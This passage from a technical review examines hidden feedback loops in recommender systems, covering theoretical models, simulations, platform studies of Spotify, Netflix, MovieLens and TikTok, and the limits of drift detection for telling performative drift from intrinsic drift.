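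| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Takes the highest optimistic estimates, after trying every unseen item | Both growth rates stopped it, apart from a slight upward drift |
| Random | Gives every item the same chance | Both growth rates stopped it |

With the fixed catalogue, all the recommenders except the random one soon narrowed to the five most strongly reinforced items.

A more accurate model can degenerate faster, so an improvement in accuracy after a release doesn't show that the loop is harmless. The oracle drove interests to extremes faster than Thompson sampling or UCB, which have to learn from clicks. But lower accuracy doesn't always slow degeneration. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the oracle's scores, degeneration sped up, because the noise occasionally surfaced items in which interest grew faster than in the current favourites. Larger amounts of noise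 slowed it down.

Exploration alone doesn't rule out a loop either. Under the random recommender, each item appears in 5% of the steps, so a user's interest in it still changes, at about a twentieth of the speed it would if the system always showed it. The concentration measures would not detect this because exposure stays even. Exploration traffic can correct a wrong estimate, as in the two-song app, but it doesn't stop a user's interest in an item from growing each time the system shows it.

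In 2021, Facebook published a summary of a similar model, which it calls preference amplification. Users' preferences drift slightly towards recommendations that suit them, and the system picks items at random with probabilities that depend on their scores. Even with mild drift, the model has no fixed point at which preferences stop changing. A parameter β controls how strongly the system favours the top scores. Amplification was stronger when β was high, which makes the choice less random. Jiang and colleagues found the same for large amounts of noise but not for small ones.

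Whether an interest runs away also depends on what happens to it outside the app. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, extended the model in two ways. In one version, the user's interest fluctuates around its mean, so that clicks become less predictable. The loop still occurs however large the fluctuations are, although it grows more slowly. In the other, the user sometimes loses interest and starts afresh. With probability q per step, interest keeps only a fraction s of its value and otherwise returns to a typical starting level. Expected interest then stays below

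E[δ] · (1/((1 − s)q) − 1)

In their simulation, a click adds 0.005 to interest on average. If users forget completely (s = 0) once in every 100 steps, interest is bounded at about 0.5, which corresponds to a click rate of 62%. If they forget once in every 1,000 steps, the bound is 5 and the click rate is 99%. Neither case meets the mathematical definition of a runaway loop, because interest stays bounded, but in the second the user clicks almost every time. The theorems show whether interest has a limit, but a platform would also need to know how high that limit is.

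### Narrowing without any change of taste

In all these models, showing an item changes how much the user likes it. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that recommendations can narrow even if tastes are fixed and the system never stops randomising.

One example is a system that suggests papers to cite. A machine-learning researcher notices papers from their own field with probability 0.9 and physics papers with probability 0.6. Once the researcher notices a paper, the chance of citing it is 0.8 in either field, so the two fields are equally relevant. The observed citation rates are 0.72 for machine-learning papers and 0.48 for physics papers. In each round, the system recommends papers from each field in proportion to the citations that field received in the previous round, then retrains on the new citations.

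If q_v and q_w are the two observed rates and c = q_v/q_w, the first field's share of recommendations after t rounds approaches

1 − 1/(1 + c^t)

With c = 1.5, the machine-learning share rises from 50% to 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. Random choice doesn't prevent narrowing here either, even though every field keeps some chance of selection at each round.

The system fails because it counts citations without dividing by the number of recommendations. Physics gets fewer citations partly because the system recommends fewer physics papers, and the system then treats the shortfall as evidence that physics is less relevant. If it divided each field's citations by its recommendations, it would estimate 0.72 and 0.48 at every round, and the shares would settle at 60% and 40%. A team looking for a loop can therefore check whether the training pipeline records what the system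 showed or only what people chose.

Gupta and colleagues propose a correction that removes the difference in how often people notice each field. If the fields are equally relevant, c becomes 1 and their shares stay equal. In a simulation with 410 papers and 20 recommendations for each, the proportion of same-field recommendations rose over successive retrainings without the correction, and adding the correction eliminated the loop. But the corrected system still compounds real differences in relevance. If relevance were 0.80 in one field and 0.76 in the other, the formula would give the first field 93% of recommendations after 50 rounds, which is far out of proportion to its advantage in relevance.

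### Loops that make errors shrink

A similar analysis applies to systems that predict a number instead of choosing items. The standard example, from Khritankov's *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (2021), is a model that predicts house prices. Suppose sellers ask for the predicted price and buyers pay it. The sale then enters the training data with a prediction error of zero, even if the house would otherwise have sold for 10% more.

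Khritankov (2023), in *Positive feedback loops lead to concept drift in machine learning systems*, derived conditions under which such loops occur. They depend on how many of the predictions people use (usage) and how closely people follow the ones they use (adherence). Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, describe the process as a rule that turns the distribution of prediction errors at one step, f_t, into the distribution at the next. In the simplest case,

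f_t(x) = ψ_t · f_0(ψ_t · x)

where ψ_t is a scaling factor. If ψ_t is 2, every error is half its original size and the density of errors at zero has doubled. If ψ_t grows without limit, all errors pile up at zero, which the paper calls a positive feedback loop. If ψ_t falls to zero, the errors spread out without limit, which it calls error amplification. Theorem 3 proves the same two limits for any system whose error distribution stays below a curve of this form.

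Based on the theory, Veprikov and colleagues track the density of errors at zero, the share of errors within a small distance of zero, and the errors' standard deviation and other moments. In a positive loop, the density and share rise and the standard deviation falls. The opposite happens in error amplification.

The simulation used linear regression models and two artificial datasets of 2,000 records each. At each step, with a probability equal to the usage rate, it replaced a true outcome with a value drawn around the model's prediction. The variance of these values was s times the model's current error variance, so s = 0 means that people follow the prediction exactly. With full usage, errors shrank towards zero when s = 0 and grew without limit when s = 3. With 10% usage and s = 0.9, their distribution hardly changed. These results are roughly what the set-up would predict, since each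 replacement multiplies the error variance by s.

These measures are hard to use as alarms because errors also shrink when a model improves. In the house-price example, the training data can't show whether a feedback loop or a better model reduced the errors. To tell them apart, an analyst would need sales in which neither the buyer nor the seller saw the prediction.

### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

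The theoretical models have one user or a few categories, while simulations can include hundreds of users and the recommenders that researchers use. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) built an early and much-cited simulation. According to Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, the users in that simulation have limited knowledge of how much they will like each item, and the recommendation algorithms made their behaviour more alike.

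Barlacchi and colleagues published a more detailed simulation in February 2026. They used purchase records from Amazon, with 1,021 users and 1,448 items, and listening records from the music site Last.fm, with 366 users and 9,254 artists. The Amazon "items" include "coffee" and "electrical outlet", so they seem to be product categories rather than individual products. They trained eight recommenders on the first months of each dataset, then simulated 24 months of choices, retraining the recommender at the end of each month. They ran every configuration five times.

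The adoption rate η is the probability that a user makes a given choice from a list of 20 recommendations, where higher-scoring items are more likely to be chosen. Otherwise the user chooses independently. The researchers tried rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. At a rate of 0, the recommender has no influence.

On the Amazon data, more adoption generally meant more concentrated demand. With the recommender SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient after 24 months was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. SpectralCF and two other recommenders, BPR and DCN-V2, also more than doubled the average overlap between users. With SpectralCF, coffee, the most popular item, got 36% more purchases at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets got 86% fewer. On Last.fm, the effects were much smaller. The collective Gini changed little and often peaked at intermediate adoption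 rates, and overlap rose by at most about 15%.

These comparisons hold the users fixed and change only the recommender's influence, so they show that the recommender caused the differences in outcome within the simulation. It is less clear whether the feedback loop was responsible. In an accuracy test before the simulation began, SpectralCF's recommendations on the Amazon data covered only 1.7% of the catalogue, or about 25 items. A system that recommends the same 25 items to everyone will concentrate demand even without retraining. Isolating the loop's effect would require comparing each recommender with a frozen copy of itself, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

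The same test suggests that engineers could use simple measures such as coverage to identify risky recommenders before launch. DCN-V2 had 4% coverage and BPR had 7%, while the five recommenders with the highest coverage had between 39% and 71%. The three with the lowest coverage before the simulation made users most alike two years later, and their collective Gini rose most sharply with adoption. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from eight recommenders on one dataset.

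Individual users' consumption was more even at the end of runs with higher adoption (clearly on Last.fm, only slightly on Amazon), but it became less even over time within every run. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the gain in diversity is an illusion and that the feedback loop progressively narrows what people consume.

That conclusion depends on what happened at zero adoption. The paper reports that the individual Gini rose "for all adoption rates", which included zero, although its breakdown by recommender covers only rates of 0.2 and 0.8. Nobody follows recommendations at zero adoption, so the recommender can't have caused the rise there. The paper also reports that the trajectory was similar at every rate, and that adoption mainly affected its starting level. The downward trend in individual diversity is therefore not evidence that the recommender caused it.

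A more likely cause is how the simulation models independent choice. When simulated users choose for themselves, 40% of the candidates are items popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own past favourites, and 20% are unfamiliar items picked at random. The attraction of a popular item is proportional to the user's own Gini coefficient, so a user whose consumption becomes less even is drawn more strongly to popular items, which can make it less even still. This feedback loop continues even when the recommender has no influence.

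The collective results on Amazon hold up better under the same check. Concentration rose over time at every adoption rate, but with higher adoption it rose faster at first and ended higher. The recommender's contribution is the gap between those curves and the zero-adoption curve, rather than the slope of any one curve.

### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write user profiles, invent additional training examples or pick the recommendations. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested one system of each type on data about films, books and local businesses. It looked for problems in three phases: the text and data that the language model generates, the recommendations, and what happens when the recommendations return as training data.

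The simulation divides the period after a cutoff date into five parts. In each part, the system recommends to every active user as many items as that user actually consumed. A mixing coefficient α determines what enters the training data. With α = 1, all the new records are recommendations, logged as if the user had consumed them. With α = 0.5, half are recommendations and half are the user's real choices. The system then retrains.

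Many of the problems were there from the start. On the film data, 93% of the occupations that the language model inferred for users were wrong, and it labelled many users "film critics", an occupation that doesn't exist in the dataset. The system that directly picked recommendations named items that weren't in the catalogue in 4% of cases for films and 13% for local businesses. On all three datasets, the other two systems recommended items that were more popular than the ones people actually consumed.

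| Indicator (α = 1) | Period 1 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity of recommendations, compared with real consumption | Higher for two of the three systems | Popularity had risen further |
| Wrong occupations in profiles, films | 93% | Still above 93% |
| Users inferred to be male, films | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| Distance between two groups of users inside the model, films | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| Recall (share of real choices that the system recommended), films | Starting value | Down by up to 6% |

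The false occupations were bad but stable, so a team that monitored only for change would never have been alerted. The distance between user groups grew most. To measure it, Park and colleagues split users into two clusters by their final numerical representations, then traced the same users back to the beginning. Groups chosen by where they end up tend to look more separate at the end, so some growth is expected. A conventional recommender analyzed the same way showed much weaker separation or none, which suggests that selection doesn't fully explain the growth. The two groups had nearly identical tastes in film genres, and it isn't clear what the separation would mean for users.

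The paper mostly compares the first period with the last, so its results don't show which indicator moved first. They can't be used to estimate lead time, the interval between a diagnostic's first reliable alarm and the visible harm.

With real choices mixed in (α = 0.5), recall on the film data rose by 24% between the first and last periods instead of falling. Park and colleagues suggest that real behaviour anchors the loop. Another possible explanation is that with α = 1 the system gets no new information about its users for the whole simulation, so recall may fall simply because the data are old. A run without retraining, or one with α = 0, would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper tests only α = 1 and α = 0.5.

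With α = 1, the item in a user's history that the language model weighted most when making a recommendation was one of the system's own earlier recommendations for 86–92% of users. With α = 0.5, this was true for 45–65% of users. The model may prefer its own output, but a preference for recent items, whatever their origin, would produce about the same drop.

### When offline scores track what users experience

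Krauth and colleagues built a simulator called RecLab to check whether offline tests reliably predict how users fare over repeated retraining. If they did, teams could detect many problems without studying the loop directly. RecLab has six artificial environments, most with 1,000 users and 1,700 items, in which the researchers know every user's true rating of every item. They trained eleven recommenders on a starting set of ratings, usually 100,000, and measured their accuracy offline in the usual way. They then let each system recommend items, collect ratings and retrain until the number of ratings had doubled.

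In all six environments, accuracy at the start predicted the average rating of the items that users later received. This was true of both nDCG, which measures how well a system puts the best items at the top, and the typical size of the errors in predicted ratings. Past a certain point, however, better scores brought hardly any improvement in ratings.

Krauth and colleagues chose the user–item pairs in their starting data uniformly at random to remove the exposure bias that a production log has. Their result shows that accuracy on a representative sample is informative, but it doesn't show how informative accuracy on a biased log would be.

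In another experiment, closer to the conditions in a real loop, the systems started with only 1,000 ratings, about one per user. The researchers compared greedy recommendation with four amounts and kinds of exploration. They measured error over the items that the system had recommended, which any company could do, and over all pairs of users and items, which is possible only in a simulation. For one of the two recommenders they tested, a standard matrix factorisation model, greedy recommendation had the lowest error on recommended items and the highest error over all pairs. More exploration made this model more accurate across the whole catalogue but made it look less accurate on the measure a company could use.

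For that recommender, exploration also lowered users' ratings, at least during the experiment. For the other, a Bayesian version of the same method, one form of exploration raised them. Exploration always improved what the system learned, even when it lowered ratings.

RecLab simulations also tested whether narrow recommendations are bad for users. In an environment where users prefer certain topics, recommenders that showed more distinct items earned higher ratings. In another, where some items are better than others for everyone, the number of distinct items was not correlated with ratings. The Gini coefficient gave the same results. A concentration measure alone therefore can't show which kind of environment a platform is in.

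### How far the assumed user decides the result

Krauth and colleagues simulated recommenders with and without changes in users' tastes, keeping everything else the same. When tastes were fixed, a recommender that showed everyone the items with the highest average ratings did no better than random choice, because no topic was more popular than another. When users could grow fonder of topics they saw often, and bored with topics they saw too often in a short time, the same recommender improved steadily. It was pushing users towards a few topics, and by the end the average preference for two of them had risen from about 3 to more than 4.5 on a five-point scale. Someone who looked only at the ratings could not tell that the system had succeeded by changing its users. CF-NADE, a neural network model, did worse when tastes could change.

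Small differences in the assumptions can reverse a prediction. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues consider a simple rule in which interest changes by a fixed proportion k at each showing, plus a constant b:

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)·μ_t + b

If k is positive, interest grows exponentially, except when it starts exactly at its balance point. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k and does not degenerate. Suppose that b is 0 and a listener's interest in a song starts at 1, which gives a click rate of 73% under the formula used earlier. With k = 0.01, the rate is 75% after ten showings and 99.9% after 200. With k = −0.01, it is 71% after ten showings and 53% after 200. The two listeners are therefore hard to tell apart early on, even though their click rates later differ widely. Choosing a single value of k for a simulation largely determines whether it will show degeneration.

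More realistic choice models don't remove this problem. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which switching between two standard models of how people choose significantly changed the predicted diversity. Their own model of independent choice seems to have produced the decline in individual diversity that they attribute to the feedback loop. Park and colleagues include fully automated runs, in which the simulation records every recommendation as accepted and users make no choices. They describe these runs as a stress test, not a realistic condition.

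The design of these simulations rules out some kinds of harm. Barlacchi and colleagues and Park and colleagues both use real records to set how much each user consumes, so no simulated user listens less, cancels a subscription or leaves, however dull the recommendations become. Jiang and colleagues simulate a single user, so popularity can't spread from one person to another in their model. None of these studies can show whether narrowing would eventually reduce a platform's total clicks or sales.

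Krauth and colleagues argue that good performance in simulation doesn't show that a recommender will work in practice, but that failure in simulation is strong evidence that it won't. The same reasoning can apply to diagnostics. If a measure rises just as much when the recommender has no influence, as the individual Gini seems to, a rise on a real platform is weak evidence of a loop. A measure that passes this test still needs realistic values for how quickly people's tastes grow, fade and restart. Khritankov and Pilkevich leave the restart probability to be estimated from real users' behaviour.

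## What platform records show without intervention

Unlike simulations, records of real people don't depend on assumed behaviour, but they can't show what would have happened without the recommender. To make up for this, some researchers compare people who take recommendations with people who don't, some follow a platform over time, and some estimate statistically what people would otherwise have chosen.

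### Comparing people, and comparing occasions

*Exploring the filter bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) studied users of MovieLens, a film-rating site run by a University of Minnesota research group. Nguyen (2014) describes the method in a blog post. The researchers dropped each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had picked those films to learn the user's tastes. They also dropped the next three months, when people may rate films they saw before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. Users in the "following" group took recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and users in the "ignoring" group never took any.

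The range of films that MovieLens recommended narrowed slightly over time. The range of films people rated also narrowed in both groups, but less among users who followed the recommendations, who also gave their films higher ratings. The MovieLens archive covers 217,267 users since 1997, according to *Recommendation algorithms*, a summary by the consultancy IntoTheMinds. The comparison covers fewer people because it includes only users with long histories and leaves out those who fell between the two groups.

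The main confounder is that users chose their own group. Suppose that recommendations have no effect and that there are two kinds of user. Browsers go from ten genres to nine over the years, while fans of a single genre go from ten to six. If 80% of followers are browsers and 80% of ignorers are fans, followers lose 1.6 genres on average and ignorers lose 3.4. Self-selection alone would then make followers narrow less than half as much as ignorers.

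Comparing each person with themselves removes this problem. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, did so for over 100 million subscribers and about 70 billion plays in the first 28 days of July 2019. They separated "organic" listening, such as searches and users' own playlists, from "programmed" listening, such as personalised playlists and radio. Their measure places every song at a point in a 40-dimensional space, where songs that often share a playlist are close together. If a listener plays song j w_j times, the song has position s_j and the listener's average position is μ, then

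GS = Σ w_j · cos(s_j, μ) / Σ w_j

A higher score means the songs are closer together and therefore less diverse. For the vast majority of listeners, programmed listening had the higher score.

This doesn't show that the recommender narrowed anyone's listening. Anderson and colleagues point out that people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want something new. A radio station built from one song is also meant to stay close to that song. The score also depends on how much someone listens. Two completely unrelated songs played equally often give a score of 0.71, while ten give 0.32, so a listener who plays fewer programmed songs than organic ones will tend to look narrower in programmed listening. The paper describes no adjustment for this in that comparison.

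The paper also reports that listeners who increased their diversity between July 2018 and July 2019 did so by moving away from programmed listening. To support this, it compares the sources of each group's plays in July 2019. The two groups differed then, but they may have differed just as much a year earlier.

Listeners with more varied habits were more likely to stay with Spotify. Among the least active subscribers, those with the narrowest listening had a one-year churn rate 30 percentage points above average, compared with 5 points above average for those with the broadest. Anderson and colleagues caution that varied listening and loyalty could both be signs of an engaged music lover.

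Their "programmed" category also combines sources that may have different effects. *Follow the guides* (2021), another study of streaming histories, found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations can push diversity in opposite directions, depending on the type of user. An average over both could hide or exaggerate a narrowing effect of the algorithm.

### What Netflix viewers would have watched

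Neither study estimates what people would have consumed under a different recommender. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, do this for Netflix, using about 2 million US users, some 7,000 titles and 35 days of viewing in February and March 2025. Their model gives title j the following value for user i on day t:

u = A_it · B_j + β_j · (1 if Netflix recommends j to i, otherwise 0) + ε

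A_it describes the user's current tastes, which the model infers from the titles they watched before. B_j describes the title, β_j is the boost it gets from a recommendation, and ε is a random term. The full model has separate boosts for three areas of the homepage. The user picks the option with the highest value, which may be to watch nothing. A boost of 1.1 would roughly triple the odds that the user watches the title rather than nothing.

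Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to want them, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the boost. The researchers account for the information about users and titles that the recommender had, and assume that any remaining variation in what it showed is unrelated to taste. They attribute this variation to the random exploration that Netflix builds into its recommender. To check the model, they used a separate five-week experiment in which Netflix showed some categories more often and others less. The model's predictions of which titles viewers would switch to correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results.

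They then replaced the recommendations in the model and recalculated what people would watch:

| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | Herfindahl index of viewing | Gini of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation, a standard method from about 2015 | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

By the Herfindahl index, the effective number of titles would fall by 30% with the popularity recommender and 27% with matrix factorisation. The Gini barely changes, which fits the earlier finding that the Herfindahl index is more sensitive to the growth of dominant items. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the current recommender as the best of the four for diversity, but random recommendations would be slightly more diverse, though they would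 greatly reduce viewing. In the same summary, Aridor suggests that recommenders of ten years ago may have had a "clustering problem" that today's has largely overcome. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a Netflix experiment with 8.5 million users, also found that better recommendations moved plays from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles.

This is the most informative of the observational comparisons because it specifies what would replace the current recommender. But it provides little evidence about feedback loops, because each replacement recommender runs on the same 35 days of data and never retrains on the viewing it causes. The tastes in A_it also come from viewing histories that built up under Netflix's own recommenders, so the model treats any earlier influence on those histories as the user's preference. The matrix factorisation model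 was a basic, untuned version, which may make the current system look better. Netflix employed five of the six authors, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

### Removing the recommender's influence from old ratings

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, attempt something more ambitious. They start with a single table of users' ratings, without dates or any record of what the system recommended, and try to recover the ratings that people would have given on their own. They acknowledge that this is impossible without strong assumptions, because any given rating might reflect the user's taste or the system's influence. They make five:

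1. The recommender predicts missing ratings from a user's ratings of similar items, and some of its predictions become real ratings. In symbols, R_obs = R_true + H ⊙ (R_obs S), where S holds the similarities between items, H marks the recommendations that users followed and agreed with, and ⊙ multiplies the tables cell by cell.
2. Since nobody knows H, a probability of acceptance can stand in for it in each round.
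3. Recommendations hardly change a user's average rating or the overall size of an item's ratings.
4. One constant α, between 0 and 1, governs all the rounds, and its effect after z rounds is α^z.
5. The feedback is weak enough for the effects of all rounds to add up to a finite total.

After subtracting each user's average and putting all items on the same scale, these assumptions give

R_obs = R_true (I − α R_trueᵀ R_true)⁻¹

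The method then uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into a set of patterns and gives each a strength σ. One pattern might be that people who like one war film like the others. Feedback leaves the patterns alone and only makes them stronger, so the original strengths follow from the observed ones:

σ_true = −1/(2α σ_obs) + √(1/(4α² σ_obs²) + 1/α)

With α = 1, an observed strength of 0.5 becomes 0.41, 2 becomes 0.78 and 10 becomes 0.95, so the strongest patterns shrink the most. Rebuilding the table with these reduced strengths gives the estimate of people's own ratings.

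Sinha and colleagues score a dataset by plotting the estimated ratings against the observed ones for each item and fitting a straight line that ignores outliers. They treat ratings far enough from the line as influenced by the recommender, and the score is the fraction of such ratings.

| Dataset | Known source of feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes, two versions) | None, according to the paper | 0.05 and 0.04 |
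| MusicLab, without download counts | None | 0.11 |
| MusicLab, with download counts | Users saw what others had downloaded | 0.15 |
| MovieLens (three versions) | Recommender | 0.28, 0.30 and 0.38 |
| Netflix | Recommender | 0.27 |

The MusicLab comparison is the best real-world check, because the two datasets have the same number of songs and similar numbers of users but differ in whether users saw download counts. The score was higher when users saw the counts. In simulations with 1,000 users and 100 items, the method also identified recommended items well, and its score rose with the recommender's true influence. However, the simulated recommender chose items by similarity, which is how the method assumes recommenders work.

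Comparisons between platforms are much less convincing. The formula reduces a strong pattern by the same amount whether a recommender created it or many people share a taste. Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 for all the real datasets rather than estimating it, so the method always removes some "feedback", even where there was none. Sites for rating beer and wine scored higher than one for fine foods, which surprised the researchers. They suggest shared features such as a wine's age might explain it, which would mean the score can rise without a recommender. They also read Netflix's lower score as a sign that its recommendations matched people's tastes better than MovieLens's did, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

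The scores for individual items look plausible. In 31 of 40 television series with several seasons, the first season scored higher than the second, as one would expect if recommendations mainly introduce people to a series. The researchers did not check the scores against a log of Netflix's recommendations, and having such a log would make much of the method unnecessary.

### Auditing a feed from outside

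Outsiders can't read a platform's logs, but they can run bot accounts by fixed rules and record what appears. A bot's interests never change, so a change in interests can't explain a narrowing feed. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave bots different interests. Each bot's feed showed more videos matching its interest, though how many more varied by topic, and the feed gradually became less diverse. The more strongly the feed amplified an interest, the less the bots engaged with hashtags they had not seen before.

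*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) measured how much of an account's feed matched a topic it had shown interest in. Each account searched for a topic and watched 25 videos on it, then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. For fitness, 76 of the 200 videos (38%) were on the topic. That is heavy personalisation, but most of the feed was still on other topics, even though the account had shown no interest in them.

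These audits show how a feed responds to one account, but not what happens when the model retrains on everyone's behaviour, because a handful of bots contributes almost nothing to the training data. A bot that watches only fitness videos may also have a narrower viewing history than any real person.

These results may also be short-lived, because *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings stayed valid only briefly. The feeds of two bots that behaved identically at the same time overlapped by only 10% on average. Auditors therefore need to know how much identical accounts differ before they can interpret a difference between accounts with different interests. The paper also concludes that the diversity of recommended videos had increased significantly over three years. This can be true even though Baumann and colleagues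 found a decline in diversity, because theirs happened within the life of an account.

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) studied the feeds of real TikTok users and found that they watched a much broader range of videos over long periods than over short ones. In a short period, they spent much of their time on a few groups of similar videos, but the groups changed over time. Similarly, if a listener plays one song all day and a different one each day, the effective number of songs is 1 for each day and 7 for the week.

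In the same study, recommended videos had fewer likes the longer someone had used the app. The researchers think TikTok moves towards niche videos as it learns about a user, which is the opposite of growing popularity bias. The videos' age could also contribute. If the researchers collected all the like counts on one date, videos from early in each user's history had more time to gather likes.

### What else changes while the records accumulate

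Heavy users of a service differ from light users, and the amount of use affects many measures even if tastes and recommendations stay the same. Suppose two listeners each choose songs at random from a catalogue of 100. If each chooses ten, they have about one in common, a Jaccard overlap of 0.05, but if each chooses 50, they have about 25 in common, an overlap of 0.33. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) adjusts for this effect. Adopting Spotify gave people larger music collections, which by itself would make their listening more alike. The adjustment reversed the conclusion, showing that adoption made their listening less alike, particularly among heavy users.

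Anderson and colleagues found that listeners over 45 had less diverse organic listening and more diverse programmed listening than those aged 18 to 24. If a service's audience gets older, its average organic diversity may therefore fall even if no individual's listening changes. Seasonal changes are easier to handle. The same study compared July with the following July, which avoids mistaking a seasonal change, such as Christmas listening, for a trend.

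Growth in the catalogue and the audience is harder to deal with. The Goodreads study by Vaez Barenji and colleagues, which covers about 876,000 users and 1.5 million books, found that the variety of genres in readers' own activity declined after 2012, the year after Goodreads introduced algorithmic recommendations. The timing fits a feedback loop, which the researchers mention as a possibility. But the decline was gradual, and the data include only public profiles that still existed in 2017 or 2018, so the early years cover only long-term users while later years also include newcomers. The study has no comparison group of readers without recommendations, and recommendations are less prominent on Goodreads than on many other platforms.

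The exposure trend is more robust to one of these problems. Vaez Barenji and colleagues calculated the Gini coefficient over every book in the dataset, including books not yet published at the time. Those books count as unexposed, which inflates the early figures, but the coefficient still rose.

Engineers keep changing the recommender. In the Netflix model, going from matrix factorisation to the current system lowers the Herfindahl index by about 27%. If a feedback loop raised the index by 5% a year, it would take more than six years to cancel out that drop. A company looking at the overall trend would see concentration fall and might conclude that it had no loop. Conversely, a new model that concentrates exposure from its first day can look like gradual feedback in the overall trend.

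*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo and Chen, 2026) describes the same difficulty from inside Netflix. Views and clicks depend on the quality of the content, the model's behaviour, how the page presents a title and the size of the title's potential audience. Controlling for these factors helps only if someone has measured them, and nobody can observe a user's underlying taste directly.

### How much of the narrowing is the users' own choice?

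People may well do most of the narrowing themselves. MovieLens users who never took recommendations narrowed more than those who did. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) presents a model of user decisions that reproduces this, with people consuming increasingly similar items even without recommendations. This is plausible, since someone who has just enjoyed a heist film can reasonably expect to enjoy another but has much less idea whether they would like a documentary. Variety also seems to be a fairly stable personal trait. On Spotify, the correlation between listeners' diversity scores in July 2018 and a year later was 0.56.

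Recent data on news reading support the same conclusion. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared recommendations and clicks on a mobile news app from January to June 2026. Because small samples look more concentrated, Park reduced each reader's recommendations to the same number as their clicks. Among the 251 readers with enough data, clicks were still more concentrated across news categories than recommendations, with an index 0.082 higher. If the recommendations had an index of 0.20, equivalent to five equally common categories, the clicks would be equivalent to about three and a half.

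Zielnicki and colleagues' results also suggest a large role for taste. They compared how likely people were to watch a title that Netflix recommended to them with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arose because Netflix picked people who were already more likely to watch it. The general effect of being shown a title accounted for 7%, and the remaining 42% came from picking people who respond more strongly to the recommendation.

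But some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. MovieLens users who ignored recommendations still used a site whose recommendations were narrowing, and they may have differed from the start from users who followed them. In Park's data, only 11.3% of comparable clicks went to an article in that day's logged recommendations, barely more than the 9.1% expected if articles were drawn at random from the same day's pool. Most clicks therefore went to articles that readers found elsewhere in the app, such as in headlines or notifications. The people or systems that chose those articles may have caused part of the concentration.

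Most of these studies also measure how varied each person's consumption is, which is not the main concern with a degenerate feedback loop. In Aridor and colleagues' model, recommendations reduce the narrowing of each person's consumption but make different people's consumption more alike. The two-song app fails even though listeners freely choose to click on song A.

When listeners grow fonder of what the app plays, it may not be possible to divide responsibility for the narrowing between their tastes and the app. The narrowing would stop if their tastes stopped responding, and it would slow greatly if the app chose at random. Each contribution depends on the other, so they don't add up to 100%. A company can still estimate how much narrower consumption is under its recommender than under a specific alternative, as the Netflix study does. This requires differences in exposure that are unrelated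 to taste, which Netflix had largely because its recommender included random exploration.

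## Adding noise to live predictions

A team whose recommender lacks the kind of random exploration Netflix uses can create similar variation by adding a small random number to each live prediction and recording it. Since this number is unrelated to the users and items, the published predictions must have affected any later predictions or outcomes that correlate with it.

### Why monitoring alone can't identify the cause

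Predictions resemble each other from one day to the next even without feedback. Suppose the music app scores each song in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a click, so that 0 means a 50% chance and −2.2 means 10%. The usual scores of different songs have a standard deviation of 2, and each song fluctuates around its own usual score with a standard deviation of 0.36. Because a song that is popular today is usually still popular tomorrow, a regression of tomorrow's scores on today's has a slope of about 0.97 without feedback. Any real feedback would be mixed in with that effect.

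Changes in the data are just as ambiguous. Engineers use the term concept drift for any change over time in the inputs a model receives or in how those inputs relate to outcomes, and many teams run detectors that raise an alarm when recent data look different. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) points out that these detectors infer drift from a model's statistics rather than observing it directly. Those statistics could change in the same way whether listeners' tastes changed on their own or the app changed them.

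In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and define the model's performative risk as its average error on D(θ). In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to drift. They call a change in the data performative drift if the deployed model causes it, and intrinsic drift if it has any other cause.

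Two standard drift detectors were tested on simulated data in which predictions changed which cases arrived next. ADWIN, which monitors the incoming data for changes, detected the drift at all but the lowest strength when paired with a simple threshold model. But it would have raised the same alarm for intrinsic drift, which the model's predictions don't cause. DDM, which monitors for rising errors, never detected the drift because the loop didn't raise the model's error rate.

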